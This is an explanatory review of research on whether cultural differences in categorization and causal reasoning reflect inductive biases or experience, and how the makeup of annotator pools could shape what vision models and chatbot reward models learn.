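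When sorting the words, the researchers used image searches to decide whether a word mainly referred to an animal or to food. Only 3 of the first 20 pictures for the English word "chicken" showed the animal, compared with 19 of 20 for the Mandarin word *jī*, because Mandarin has a separate word for the meat. They therefore classed "chicken" as food and *jī* as an animal. An English speaker who doesn't match "chicken" with "cow" might be thinking of chicken as food.

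These measures describe how people use words in writing, and none of them involved asking anyone which things are alike. They include what people know from handling and watching things only if people write about it. They are therefore quite informative about the text that language models learn from, but less informative about what an annotator would say when looking at two pictures.

### What is most and least shared

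Thompson and colleagues expected that, if everyone divided up the world in the same natural way, words for concrete things would match best across languages. They found no reliable relationship between concreteness and alignment:

| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Numbers, times and close relatives (the best-aligned words) | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
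| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather | 0.12 |

When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average alignment score was only 0.53, so perfect alignment is not a realistic standard. Compared with that average, "dog" and "food" are fairly well shared, but "feather" is not.

Words for numbers, times and relatives belong to tightly organized systems. Societies that count in tens all have to relate five to ten in the same way, and a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organize most words for close relatives. Some of this agreement between languages comes from inventions that spread between societies, not from an innate way of seeing. Other inventions have also left traces, such as the French word for 80, which is built from four twenties. Words for large numbers have lower alignment when two languages build them differently.

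Lewis and colleagues did find that concrete words were more similar across languages than abstract ones. They attribute the disagreement to their larger sample of 10,000 words and to comparing each word with all the others, rather than only with its 100 nearest neighbours. So how widely people share the meanings of concrete words seems to depend partly on which other words researchers compare them with.

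Agreement between languages was also higher within clusters of related words than between clusters. Words for foods and words for parts of the body each group together in much the same way in different languages, but the relations between such groups vary more. In the essays, the correlation between languages was 0.058 higher on average for words in the same cluster. This gap was small but very consistent across the 595 possible pairs of languages. If writing reflects judgment, people in different places are more likely to agree about how the earth resembles the sun than about how either relates to something sacred.

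## Whether the differences replicate and whether they are differences of bias

Some of the differences described so far, including the American preference for rules, shrank or reversed when other researchers tested for them again. A difference has to replicate before it is worth asking whether it is a difference of inductive bias. Even then, it could come from differences in experience or in how people read the question.

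### Repeating twelve tasks

Cao, Carstensen and colleagues (2024), in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, gave American and Chinese adults a dozen tasks from earlier cross-cultural research. The tasks included judging the size of circles, spotting changes between two pictures and drawing one's family. Five tasks showed robust differences in the expected direction, five showed no difference, and two showed small differences in the opposite direction.

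One very large difference replicated. When adults described pictures from memory after a brief look, Americans mentioned the main object first about 90% of the time, while Chinese adults began with the background about as often as with the main object. Carstensen and colleagues, who later gave the same task to children, put the adult gap at 1.57 standard deviations. The difference in attribution also replicated when adults read a crime story and explained the criminal's motives. The adults did not differ in how often they chose a sticker of an unusual colour, or on a puzzle designed for toddlers about a musical toy.

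Carstensen and colleagues note that five successes out of twelve is in line with large replication projects across psychology. A replication can also fail because the task changed. In the original study of unusual colours, people chose a pen, whereas Cao and colleagues offered adults a picture of a dinosaur sticker, and the adults may not have cared which one they got.

The sticker task went wrong in a different way with children. Chinese children chose the unusual colour more often than American children did. The experimenter had presented the choice as a guessing game, and picking the only yellow sticker among four blue ones made the guess easy. Many of the older children, especially in China, announced their choice. Carstensen and colleagues suspect that the task measured how much the children wanted to cooperate rather than how much they liked being different.

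*Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication* (2021), an earlier report from the same team, found few of the expected differences among university students in the two countries. This fits Nisbett's suspicion that student samples understate cultural differences, but it also fits the simpler view that some of the differences never existed.

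### The triad task in three countries

The triad task was among the twelve, and other studies also provide evidence for it. The 2004 result held up in the large online replication that Wang and colleagues had preregistered. Le, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-examining cross-cultural similarity judgments using language statistics*, repeated the comparison between the United States and China and added Vietnam, which has a long history of Chinese cultural influence.

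The final sample was 119 Americans, 149 Chinese and 110 Vietnamese, mostly young and well educated. Each person judged 105 triads, mixed with 105 filler questions such as whether a lizard or a toad is more closely related to a bird. The Chinese participants chose the thematic match 65% of the time, the Vietnamese 60% and the Americans 56%.

The difference between China and the United States was reliable. It comes to about 0.64 standard deviations, calculated from the averages and spreads that Le and colleagues report. If we picked one Chinese and one American participant at random, the Chinese participant would have made more thematic choices about two times in three, so the groups overlapped a great deal. The Americans also made more thematic choices than taxonomic ones, as they had in the comparison with Italy, so they look taxonomic only when compared with a more thematic group.

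The Vietnamese participants did not differ reliably from either of the other groups, so the data don't settle which country Vietnam resembles more. Le and colleagues excluded 62 of the 199 people they recruited in Vietnam for missing three or more of ten attention checks, compared with 8 of 200 in the United States. They suspect that some Vietnamese participants were unfamiliar with such checks and tried out different answers. They originally planned to exclude anyone who missed a single check, which would have left 57 people from Vietnam. They relaxed the rule and report broadly similar results either way.

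### Does a single style lie behind the differences?

The theory of analytic and holistic styles predicts a divide between Western and East Asian countries on many kinds of task.

*Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. The students did three quick visual tasks, which involved looking at figures such as a large letter made of many small ones, or finding a simple shape hidden inside a complicated one. Lacko and colleagues used reaction times to estimate how readily each person processed parts and wholes.

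The countries differed, but not in the way the theory predicts. *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026), a summary from the University of the Philippines, notes that the Filipino students' results closely resembled the Slovak students'. Individualism, which the theory connects with analytic thinking, was associated with both analytic and holistic processing. The researchers also found no type of person who was strong in one and weak in the other, though we might expect to see one if the two were opposite ends of a scale.

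However, participants in this study did not sort or match anything, and a person who is quick to notice the small letters could still pair the cow with the grass. The only East Asian sample was from Taiwan, and there were no samples from the United States or mainland China, so the study does not contradict the triad results. It does count against the idea that a single contrast extends from basic perception to categorization and holds worldwide.

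If one style produces all the differences, people who give holistic answers on one task should also tend to give them on others. Na and colleagues tested this in *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (2010), using ten measures of how independent or interdependent people are and ten of how analytically or holistically they think. According to Carstensen and colleagues' summary, the study found little evidence that consistent differences between individuals explained the differences between groups.

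Two populations can differ widely on average even when individuals' answers barely correlate across tasks. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and everyone in one population has a 60% chance of giving a holistic answer to each task, while everyone in the other has a 40% chance. The first population will average 12 holistic answers and the second 8. But within either population, knowing someone's answer to one task doesn't help predict their answer to another. If we combine equal numbers from both populations, the correlation between any two tasks is still only 0.04.

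Weak correlations can also result from poor measurement. Suppose two tasks each have a reliability of 0.3, where 1 means no random error. Their expected correlation is then at most √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3, even if a single trait determines both. Carstensen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had this problem, because several included only a few questions. Poor measurement could therefore hide some consistency, but that possibility is not evidence of a single style.

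This means that a quick test of holistic perception would be a bad way to find annotators who sort thematically. It also weakens the idea that interdependence makes a person's thinking holistic in general. Interdependence might still matter at the level of a society, if the society's customs and schools teach each habit separately.

"East Asian" is also a doubtful category. Students in Hong Kong and Beijing answered triads differently, and Korean undergraduates followed rules where the theory predicts they would go by resemblance. *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures* (Carstensen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which Korean mothers described scenes mainly by their foreground objects, much as North American adults do, although Korean adults as a whole tend to attend to context. Mothers who focused more on objects had preschool children who did too. If a habit of attention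 can change within a generation, a national average may go out of date quickly.

### Meeting cows with grass or with chickens

The triad difference between China and the United States is one of those that have replicated. Psychologists have usually taken it to mean that people in the two countries have different notions of similarity. Le and colleagues propose that people in both countries may share the same notion but have different experiences. People everywhere might judge two things to be related partly because they have often seen or heard of them together. Someone who has encountered cows with grass more often than with chickens would then group the cow with the grass, and someone with the opposite experience would group it with the chicken.

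Suppose person A has seen cows with chickens 70 times and with grass 30 times, while person B has seen them with chickens 30 times and with grass 70 times. If each chooses what goes with a cow in proportion to what they have seen, A picks grass 30% of the time and B picks it 70% of the time. If both then see the same 900 further pairings, half with grass and half with chickens, A's figure rises to 480 out of 1,000, or 48%, and B's falls to 52%. If they had instead disagreed because B cares more about what cows eat than about what kind of thing they are, the shared experience might not have made their choices more similar.

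Le and colleagues used text as a rough substitute for how often people have encountered things together, such as cows and grass, because this can't be counted directly. They took word embeddings that the program fastText had computed separately for English, Mandarin and Vietnamese from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. For each triad, they measured the distance from the first word to each of the two options. The predicted share of thematic choices is the taxonomic distance divided by the sum of the two distances. If "cow" is 0.7 from "grass" and 0.3 from "chicken", 30% of people are predicted to choose grass.

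Distance between embeddings is not quite the same as how often two words occur together. "Cow" and "chicken" could have similar embeddings because both appear near "farm", even if writers seldom mention them in the same sentence. But Le and colleagues report similar results using simple counts of words occurring together.

Each language's text, used alone, predicted the answers in all three countries, so much of what makes two things seem related is common to all three. Le and colleagues then used all three languages at once to look for anything specific to a country. In the table, larger numbers mean that a language predicted the answers more strongly, and asterisks mark statistically reliable effects.

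| Answers from | English text | Vietnamese text | Mandarin text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.96* | 2.22 | 3.18 |
| Vietnam | 2.98 | 2.75* | 4.39* |
| China | 3.32* | 1.59 | 5.31* |

The proposal implies that text in a country's main language should best predict its people's answers. English text did best predict American answers, and Mandarin text Chinese ones, but Mandarin text predicted Vietnamese answers better than Vietnamese text did. In every country, adding text in the other two languages improved the predictions. Local text may leave out part of the explanation, or each collection of text may just be a noisy measure, so that combining three gives better predictions than using one.

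A defender of the older interpretation could reply that if Chinese writers think of similarity thematically, they will write about what cows eat, and the text will then predict thematic choices without having caused them. Le and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out, but they point to the fillers as evidence for their view. Deciding whether "yesterday" or "tomorrow" is closer to "today" doesn't involve choosing between taxonomic and thematic matches, yet the embeddings predicted answers to the fillers almost as well as answers to the triads. The statistical models explained 26% of the variation for the fillers and 30% for the triads.

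The fillers show that embeddings capture relatedness in general, but not why Chinese participants chose more thematic matches than Americans, because embeddings could predict people's judgments under either explanation. Le and colleagues also found no overall difference between countries on the fillers. This is unsurprising because they decided at random which option to count as the first, so differences on particular items would tend to cancel out.

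Le and colleagues tested how well text predicts answers within each country. Their results make experience a plausible explanation for the gap between 65% and 56%, but don't show how much of the gap it explains. A more direct analysis would check whether the gap disappears once the text is taken into account.

The proposal does fit some of the older findings. Mainland Chinese students made more thematic choices in Chinese than in English, and if each language brings up its own associations, switching languages changes which experience a person draws on. The proposal could also explain why people answered particular triads so consistently while individuals varied from one triad to the next, since people in one place tend to encounter the same things together. It could also help explain why European Americans and Chinese students differed even when they all took the test in English, because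 the Chinese students had spent years seeing, hearing and reading about things in China.

### Blocks that make a toy play music

Unfamiliar objects offer a better chance of separating bias from experience. In one task for young children, an experimenter puts pairs of blocks on a box, and some pairs make it play music. For some children, the two blocks in a working pair are identical, and for others, they differ in colour and shape. The child then chooses between two new pairs, one matching and one not. Because none of these blocks has appeared before, the child can succeed only by using the relation between the blocks.

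*Context shapes early diversity in abstract thought* (2019), by Carstensen and colleagues, used this task with children in the United States and China. According to UC San Diego's *Culture Shapes How We Learn to Reason?*, nearly 400 children aged 18 to 48 months took part. Toddlers did well in both countries, but American children then got worse at around age three, while Chinese children did not.

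To find out why, the researchers made the evidence ambiguous. For example, a blue square appeared in both of the pairs that played music, each time with a different block. Either the blue square or any pair of different blocks could have been causing the music. The child chose between two blue squares and a pair of different blocks without a blue square. American three-year-olds preferred the object-based solution, and Chinese three-year-olds preferred the relational one.

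This comes much closer than a triad to the definition of an inductive bias. The children see the same data, which fit both hypotheses, and no child has prior knowledge of the toy. Carstensen, Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to priors that children learn. In their account, toddlers start with no strong expectation, and experience makes one kind of explanation seem more likely. English-speaking children learn many nouns early, which may teach them that objects and their properties are what matter. Children learning Mandarin learn relatively more verbs.

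Korean children allowed a test of this account, because their parents' speech is fairly rich in verbs but their own vocabularies lean towards nouns by about 30 months. Of 55 Korean three-year-olds who did the ambiguous task, 29 chose the relation. The data were about three times as probable if the children had no preference as if they had one. On the ordinary version of the task, Korean three-year-olds chose correctly 58% of the time for matching pairs and 60% for different ones, too close to chance to tell whether they were guessing. By age four, both Korean and American children chose correctly at least 77% of the time.

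Carstensen, Kim and colleagues take the even split as a sign that Korean children's experience pushes them in both directions. The children would also have split evenly if they had not understood the question. The researchers think this is unlikely because Korean toddlers could already recognize when matching pairs worked, choosing correctly 68% of the time. But the toddlers were at chance when different pairs worked, and the ambiguous task uses different pairs. Either way, the Korean results don't match the Chinese ones, which is further evidence against a single East Asian pattern.

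In their 2024 study of children aged 3 to 12, Carstensen and colleagues looked again for the difference between American and Chinese children and did not find it. American children chose the relation 38% of the time and Chinese children 41%. On the first question, which was closest to the original, the figures were 34% and 33%.

The later study is weaker evidence against the 2019 result than it seems. Only 7 American and 12 Chinese children in its sample were under four, the age at which the difference had appeared. The children also saw the blocks on a screen, over a video call. So no study has yet adequately retested the original finding at the right age, and the later study mainly shows that any difference does not last long. Adults in the United States, China and Korea all split about evenly between the two solutions, perhaps because they notice that the evidence is ambiguous. Developers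 collect labels from adults, so this bias probably does not reach AI systems through those labels.

Attribution seems to follow a different course. In the same sample of children, the gap between the countries was widest at about eight or nine, when American children gave the most explanations based on the person. Carstensen and colleagues compare this with a 2017 American study by Gopnik and colleagues, in which four-year-olds and young adolescents responded more to evidence about the situation than children of the ages in between. Gopnik and colleagues suggested that young children follow the evidence because they have not yet formed strong expectations. On this account, American children gradually learn a prior that favours the person, then rely on it less in adolescence, when they pay closer attention to other people. The account is reasonable, but it rests on comparing different children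 at different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up.

### Measuring a prior by repeated copying

Even the musical toy task yields only one answer per question, and that answer can reflect attention or confusion as well as a prior. Researchers can measure priors more directly by having people copy something, then copy their own copy, and so on. The copies drift towards what people expected at the start.

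Jacoby, Polak and colleagues applied this to rhythm in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music revealed by a cross-cultural comparison of rhythm priors in 15 countries* (2024). They tested 39 groups, including city dwellers and Indigenous communities. Each listener heard a random rhythm and reproduced it, and the reproduction became the next rhythm to copy. For example, a rhythm with gaps of 0.45, 0.55 and 1 second might drift to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 1:1:2.

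A small calculation shows why the copies reveal the prior. Suppose a listener expects 70% of rhythms to be even and 30% to be uneven, and hears each kind correctly 80% of the time. If a rhythm sounds even, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90, that it really is even. If it sounds uneven, the probability that it is even is 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. The listener settles on an interpretation with those probabilities and taps it. After an even rhythm, the chance of tapping an even one is therefore 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.37, or about 80%. After an uneven rhythm it is about 48%. Repeating the calculation gives the chance that each successive copy is even:

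| Copy | If the first rhythm was even | If the first rhythm was uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% |
| 2 | 73% | 63% |
| 3 | 71% | 68% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |

The starting rhythm soon stops mattering, and both columns settle at the prior of 70%. The result depends on how people choose. A listener who always tapped the more probable interpretation would end up at 50% in this example, and could end up at 100% with a stronger prior. Limits on how accurately people can tap might also affect the copies. But the method does not depend on how anyone interprets a phrase like "most closely related", which is a great advantage when comparing people who speak different languages.

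In every group that Jacoby and colleagues tested, the copies clustered around a few rhythms whose gaps formed small whole-number ratios. The groups differed in how much weight they gave each rhythm, often in line with the music played locally. The priors thus shared a structure, and culture seems to have adjusted the weights within it.

A similar method could work for the "dax". A participant would see one or two examples and guess what else is a dax. Some of those guesses would become the examples for the next round. If the chains in one country ended with "dax" meaning animals and those in another with it meaning everything found on a farm, that would be much better evidence of different priors than a triad. Participants would still know different things about cows, but the chains would show how they generalize from that knowledge when the examples leave the answer open.

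### Which differences are differences of bias

By the test of whether people would still disagree after the same relevant experience, the main findings fall out roughly as follows.

| Finding | Best current reading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights given to different rhythms | Prior | Copying reveals it directly |
| Objects or relations at age three | Probably a prior | Same ambiguous evidence, unfamiliar toy, but no adequate repetition |
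| Diverse examples as evidence about all mammals | Mostly experience | American tree workers reasoned like the Itza' |
| Chinese and American explanations of physical events | Mostly experience | Physics education seemed to remove the difference |
| Triads in China and the United States | Undecided | Text predicts the answers, but cause and effect are unclear |
| Explaining behaviour by person or situation | Undecided | People may differ in expectations or in attention to evidence |
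| Sorting of fish by two groups in Wisconsin | Undecided | Similar expertise, but perhaps different purposes |
| Rules or resemblance | No settled difference | Later results went the other way |

The large difference in how people describe pictures is hard to place in this scheme. It replicates well, but describing a scene is not generalizing from it. It could still affect generalization, because someone who notices the background has more evidence about the situation, so two people with identical priors might draw different conclusions from the same scene. Carstensen, Kim and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese mothers talked to their children about context more than Canadian mothers did. The two groups of children, aged seven to nine, differed in attention when they were with their parents but not when tested alone.

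Triads are the most important of the undecided cases because so much of the theory rests on them. To help settle them, researchers could teach Chinese and American participants about invented animals and plants, controlling how often each animal appears with its food and with others of its kind. If both groups then matched the new things the same way, experience would better explain the original gap. If the Chinese participants still preferred the food, a difference in bias would be more likely. Le and colleagues caution that such an experiment can show only that experience can change people's judgments, not where the existing difference came from.

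## How a narrow pool of annotators can shape what a model learns

The labels used to train a model on people's judgments don't show whether an answer came from priors, experience or a particular reading of the question. Developers could therefore pass on a difference between populations to a model even though psychologists have not settled its cause. Vision models could pick it up from judgments about which pictures are alike, and chatbots from judgments about which answers are better.

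### Teaching vision models which things are alike

A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and treats pictures with similar representations as alike. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that such models handle fine distinctions fairly well, such as those between dog breeds, but organize broader categories poorly. One standard model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they shared a texture, colour or background. The researchers tried to correct this with human judgments. Shallow Review, a directory of AI safety research, lists the study under the research agenda *Human inductive biases*.

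The judgments came from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the others. The task resembles the triad task, since picking the grass as the odd one out amounts to pairing the cow with the chicken.

Muttenthaler and colleagues began by building a "teacher". They took SigLIP, a large model trained on pictures and captions, and added one adjustable layer that reweights and mixes the numbers in its representations. The similarity *s* of two pictures depends on these adjusted numbers. For any three pictures, a formula turns the similarities into the probability that a given pair is the closest:

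P(cow and chicken) = e^*s*(cow, chicken) / (e^*s*(cow, chicken) + e^*s*(cow, grass) + e^*s*(chicken, grass))

If the similarities are 2 for the cow and the chicken, 1 for the cow and the grass, and 0 for the chicken and the grass, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusted the added layer until the teacher's probabilities were close to those estimated from human choices. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report in a preprint with the same title that this raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%, where guessing would give 33%.

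The teacher then answered ten million new odd-one-out questions about pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. Finally, the researchers trained other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's answers. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), Lampinen and Greff explain that they didn't train the students directly on the human choices because those choices cover only a few thousand pictures, and large models quickly overfit them and forget earlier skills.

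The student models generalized better afterwards. When they learned new categories from one labelled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model did 2.7 times as well on pictures of pets. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

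This is good evidence that human judgments can improve a model, but weaker evidence that one way of judging is best for every purpose, because most of these tests involve identifying what kind of thing a picture shows. That gives an advantage to a model that groups pictures by kind. A test of which things occur together might have given a different result.

Lampinen and Greff give an example similar to the cow and the grass. In a map of one model's representations, pictures of a buffalo, a spider and some grass were close together before the training and far apart after it. More generally, pictures from the same broad category moved closer together and pictures from different categories moved apart, so the student models shifted towards matching by kind. They probably lost no knowledge of what buffalo eat, since the pictures may have been close at first because of their green backgrounds.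 But the model now agrees less with an annotator who would pair the buffalo with the grass.

The student models also became more like one another, although developers had trained them in quite different ways. If the human choices reflected a local bias, several models could acquire it.

### Who chose the odd one out

The training data came from THINGS, a project on how people perceive objects. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* that 12,340 workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied 4.7 million usable choices. They were paid $0.10 for every 20 choices. Workers could report their gender and ethnicity, and later their age, but the paper's description of the participants doesn't list their countries. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, cite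 a 2018 report that 75% of the platform's workers were in the United States and 16% in India. The mix of countries may have been different for this task.

The choice of objects was also American, since the 1,854 objects in THINGS come from nouns that people can picture and name in American English, according to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*. That study separates an object's appearance and kind from the settings in which people find it. The original task let each worker decide which of these mattered but asked them all to focus on the object, which could have favoured matches by kind.

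To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgments called Levels. They recruited 508 people through Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, and kept the answers of 473. According to the preprint, participants had to be aged 18 to 50 and fluent in English. The demographic survey asked only about gender and age, according to Born's *Human Evaluation (HumanEval) Codebook* (2024), so the published answers can't show whether choices varied by country or schooling. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people's representations may vary across cultures.

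The people who supplied the training data and the test were recruited in similar ways, so a high score would not reveal a slant they shared. There are still reasons to think such a slant is small. Three objects picked at random seldom include both a match by kind and a match by relation, so most of the questions in THINGS don't involve choosing between them. When an aligned model and an unaligned one disagreed, every participant sided with the aligned model more often. Much of the training seems to have corrected mistakes that hardly anyone would make, such as grouping a lizard with a fruit.

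### When disagreement counts as noise

If people disagree about a question, no model can match all of them, so researchers often estimate a noise ceiling, the best score they think a model could achieve given how much people differ. For THINGS it is about 67%. For Levels, five people judged each set of pictures, and the researchers compared each person's choice with the majority choice of the other four.

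| Pictures in the set | Students before training | Students after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

In the first row, the trained students agree with the majority more often than people do. This can happen because more typical answers score higher. Suppose 65% of a large group pairs the cow with the chicken. A model that always gives this answer matches the majority every time, while people match it 65% of the time on average. Someone who consistently pairs the cow with the grass never matches it. A score above the ceiling can therefore mean that a model has learned the majority's answer and dropped the others.

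Other tests of human-likeness use similar ceilings. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models on six such tests. In one, people judge which of two distorted images looks more like an original, and the ceiling is their consistency, 83%. Another divides a model's score by the agreement among people, so the highest expected score is 1. A third, CIFAR-10H, is more informative because it measures how well a model reproduces the whole spread of human answers. Even there, a 60–40 split could come from people who are all unsure, or from two groups who are each certain of a different answer.

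Researchers can check whether disagreement among annotators is noise. If people repeat their own answers more often than they match other people's, some of the disagreement must come from stable differences between them. Hebart and colleagues designed the THINGS task to allow this comparison by showing 1,000 sets of pictures to the same workers twice and also to different workers.

*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The study took a model that predicts a person's brain activity from pictures and adjusted it using similarity judgments. When it was adjusted with each person's own judgments, the model partly reproduced which people judged similarly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.57. When it was adjusted with the whole group's judgments, the correlation was −0.10, not reliably different from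 zero. Pooling the judgments erased a real pattern of differences between individuals. It could erase differences between populations in the same way, though the study doesn't show that populations differ.

### From comparisons to rewards

Reward models for chatbots learn from annotators' choices between two answers. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a reward *r* and relates the rewards to people's choices:

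P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If annotators prefer *a* with probability *p*, the gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose the question is what goes with a cow, and the answers are "chicken" and "grass". 80% of annotators choose "chicken", the taxonomic answer, three times in four, and the other 20% choose "grass", the thematic answer, three times in four. The pooled share for "chicken" is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, so the reward gap is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. A chatbot that simply maximizes reward will say "chicken" every time, even though the annotators chose "grass" 35% of the time.

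Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the chatbot as it was before this stage. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of saying "chicken" by e^(gap/β). The table shows the result for a strong penalty (β = 1) and a weak one (β = 0.1). In the balanced pool, half the annotators lean each way.

| Starting model says "chicken" | 80–20 pool, strong penalty | 80–20 pool, weak penalty | Balanced pool, either penalty |
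|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 17% | 98% | 10% |
| 50% of the time | 65% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 94% | 99.98% | 90% |

With a weak penalty, the pool's majority decides the answer almost regardless of where the model started. With a balanced pool, the gap is zero, so training with a penalty leaves the starting model's tendencies unchanged. If that model learned a strong tendency to answer "chicken" from its training text, balancing the pool with more people who prefer "grass" would only stop the ratings from strengthening it. Without a penalty, a balanced pool produces a reward that favours neither answer, and chance could push the chatbot towards one. So a broader pool doesn't by itself produce a chatbot that represents both ways of answering.

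### Disagreement that the comparisons leave out

A share of 65% could also come from a pool in which every annotator says "chicken" 65% of the time. The reward model can't distinguish the two pools unless its training data records who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is absent from the training data, such as who the annotator was. It proves that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning combines people's choices by a voting rule called the Borda count.

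Under the Borda count, an answer scores according to how many of the alternatives each voter ranks below it. Suppose annotators also consider "milking stool" as an answer, and compare every pair of answers equally often. This time, 60% of them rank the answers by kind and 40% by relation:

| Answer | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
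| Grass | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Milking stool | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

"Grass" wins, although 60% of the annotators prefer "chicken". If the milking stool had not been among the alternatives, "chicken" would have won. Hidden disagreement therefore doesn't always favour the majority, and the result can depend on which alternatives the developer shows.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% in this example pretended to like "grass" least, its score would fall to 0.8, "milking stool" would rise to 1.0, and "chicken" would win with 1.2. As a partial remedy, they propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of just one. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree, but they would still have to find out who disagrees and why.

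Developers can also lose disagreement before training begins, by combining several people's ratings into one. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. People who rated the same response gave it different scores about 85% of the time. Training models on every rating reduced the toxicity of their answers by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes and 0.039 for training only on responses on which everyone agreed.

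The last method discarded most of the data, which could explain its poor result. But averaging the ratings left one score per response and still achieved 0.229, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Majority voting probably lost useful information about how strongly people felt. However, lowering toxicity is a different goal from representing more people, and averaging can hide a minority's views just as majority voting can.

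### Who the annotators are

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with ratings and example answers from about 40 contractors. Recent research projects have used much larger pools, but many still draw on few countries. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models with the judgments of 550 people, mainly in the United States and the United Kingdom, and attributes this concentration to who was available. Ali and colleagues describe both countries in their study as predominantly WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and their pool included too few conservatives and older adults. None of these recent pools was used to train a leading commercial chatbot, so they are only indirect evidence of whose judgments shape the systems most people use.

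The number of annotators is also a poor measure of how broad a pool is. Five hundred people who share a language and a type of schooling could be more alike than forty who don't. Nationality isn't a good proxy for how people generalize either, because Chinese and American participants overlapped a lot in the triad study by Le and colleagues.

Changing the pool may also have less effect than one might expect. Suppose the thematic shares in that study, 65% in China and 56% in the United States, also held when annotators compared two answers. The reward gap in favour of the thematic answer would then be about 0.62 with the Chinese pool and 0.24 with the American one. A chatbot that maximized reward would give the thematic answer either way. The pool would matter on questions where one population falls above 50% and the other below it, or where a strong penalty keeps the chatbot's answers closer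 to the annotators' shares.

### Whether labels depend on who gives them

Most studies of annotators' backgrounds concern offensive language and safety rather than categories or causes. In *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy and colleagues compared existing labels and models' outputs on hate speech and social acceptability with the judgments of volunteers from many countries. The labels and outputs tended to agree best with Western, college-educated and younger people. The DICES dataset, also from 2023, treats disagreement between raters as useful evidence about whether a chatbot's answer is safe.

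In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people with the same background often disagreed too. Within each of the groups used for training, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing an annotator's gender, politics or ethnicity would therefore not be enough to predict their ratings well.

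Annotators' backgrounds don't always make a visible difference. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 550 raters chose between an action that expressed a given psychological trait and one that didn't. The recorded demographic groups chose the first about equally often. But most of the raters came from two English-speaking countries, so it's unclear whether people elsewhere would have chosen the same way. Groups with similar overall rates could also have disagreed about particular cases.

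Toxicity ratings depend on values as well as inductive biases, so these studies don't measure whether annotators from different backgrounds would also generalize differently, though they make it plausible.

### Separating the pool from pretraining

Even if the labels differ, a model might not learn the annotators' way of generalizing. Annotators choose between outputs, and the model has to infer what their choices have in common. Suppose they prefer "chicken" to "grass" as a match for a cow, and "peas" to "rabbit" as a match for a carrot. Both choices fit the rule "pick the same kind of thing", but they also fit "pick something people often eat". For a bee, a model that learned the first rule would pick an ant over honey, while one that learned the second would pick honey. Which rule the model learns depends on its own inductive biases, including those it acquired in pretraining, when it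 learned to predict text.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining matters more than a group's size in the annotator pool. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with people who judged online content for moderation. The models' judgments were consistently furthest from those of the largest demographic group, which had 169 members. Models with different designs, from different organizations, showed nearly the same pattern. The paper suggests that pretraining is the cause, in which case recruiting more annotators from that group would not be enough. This remains a hypothesis because the study did not test the effect of changing the pretraining. Even the largest group can also be a minority of the pool, so other groups' ratings could still have outweighed its own when combined.

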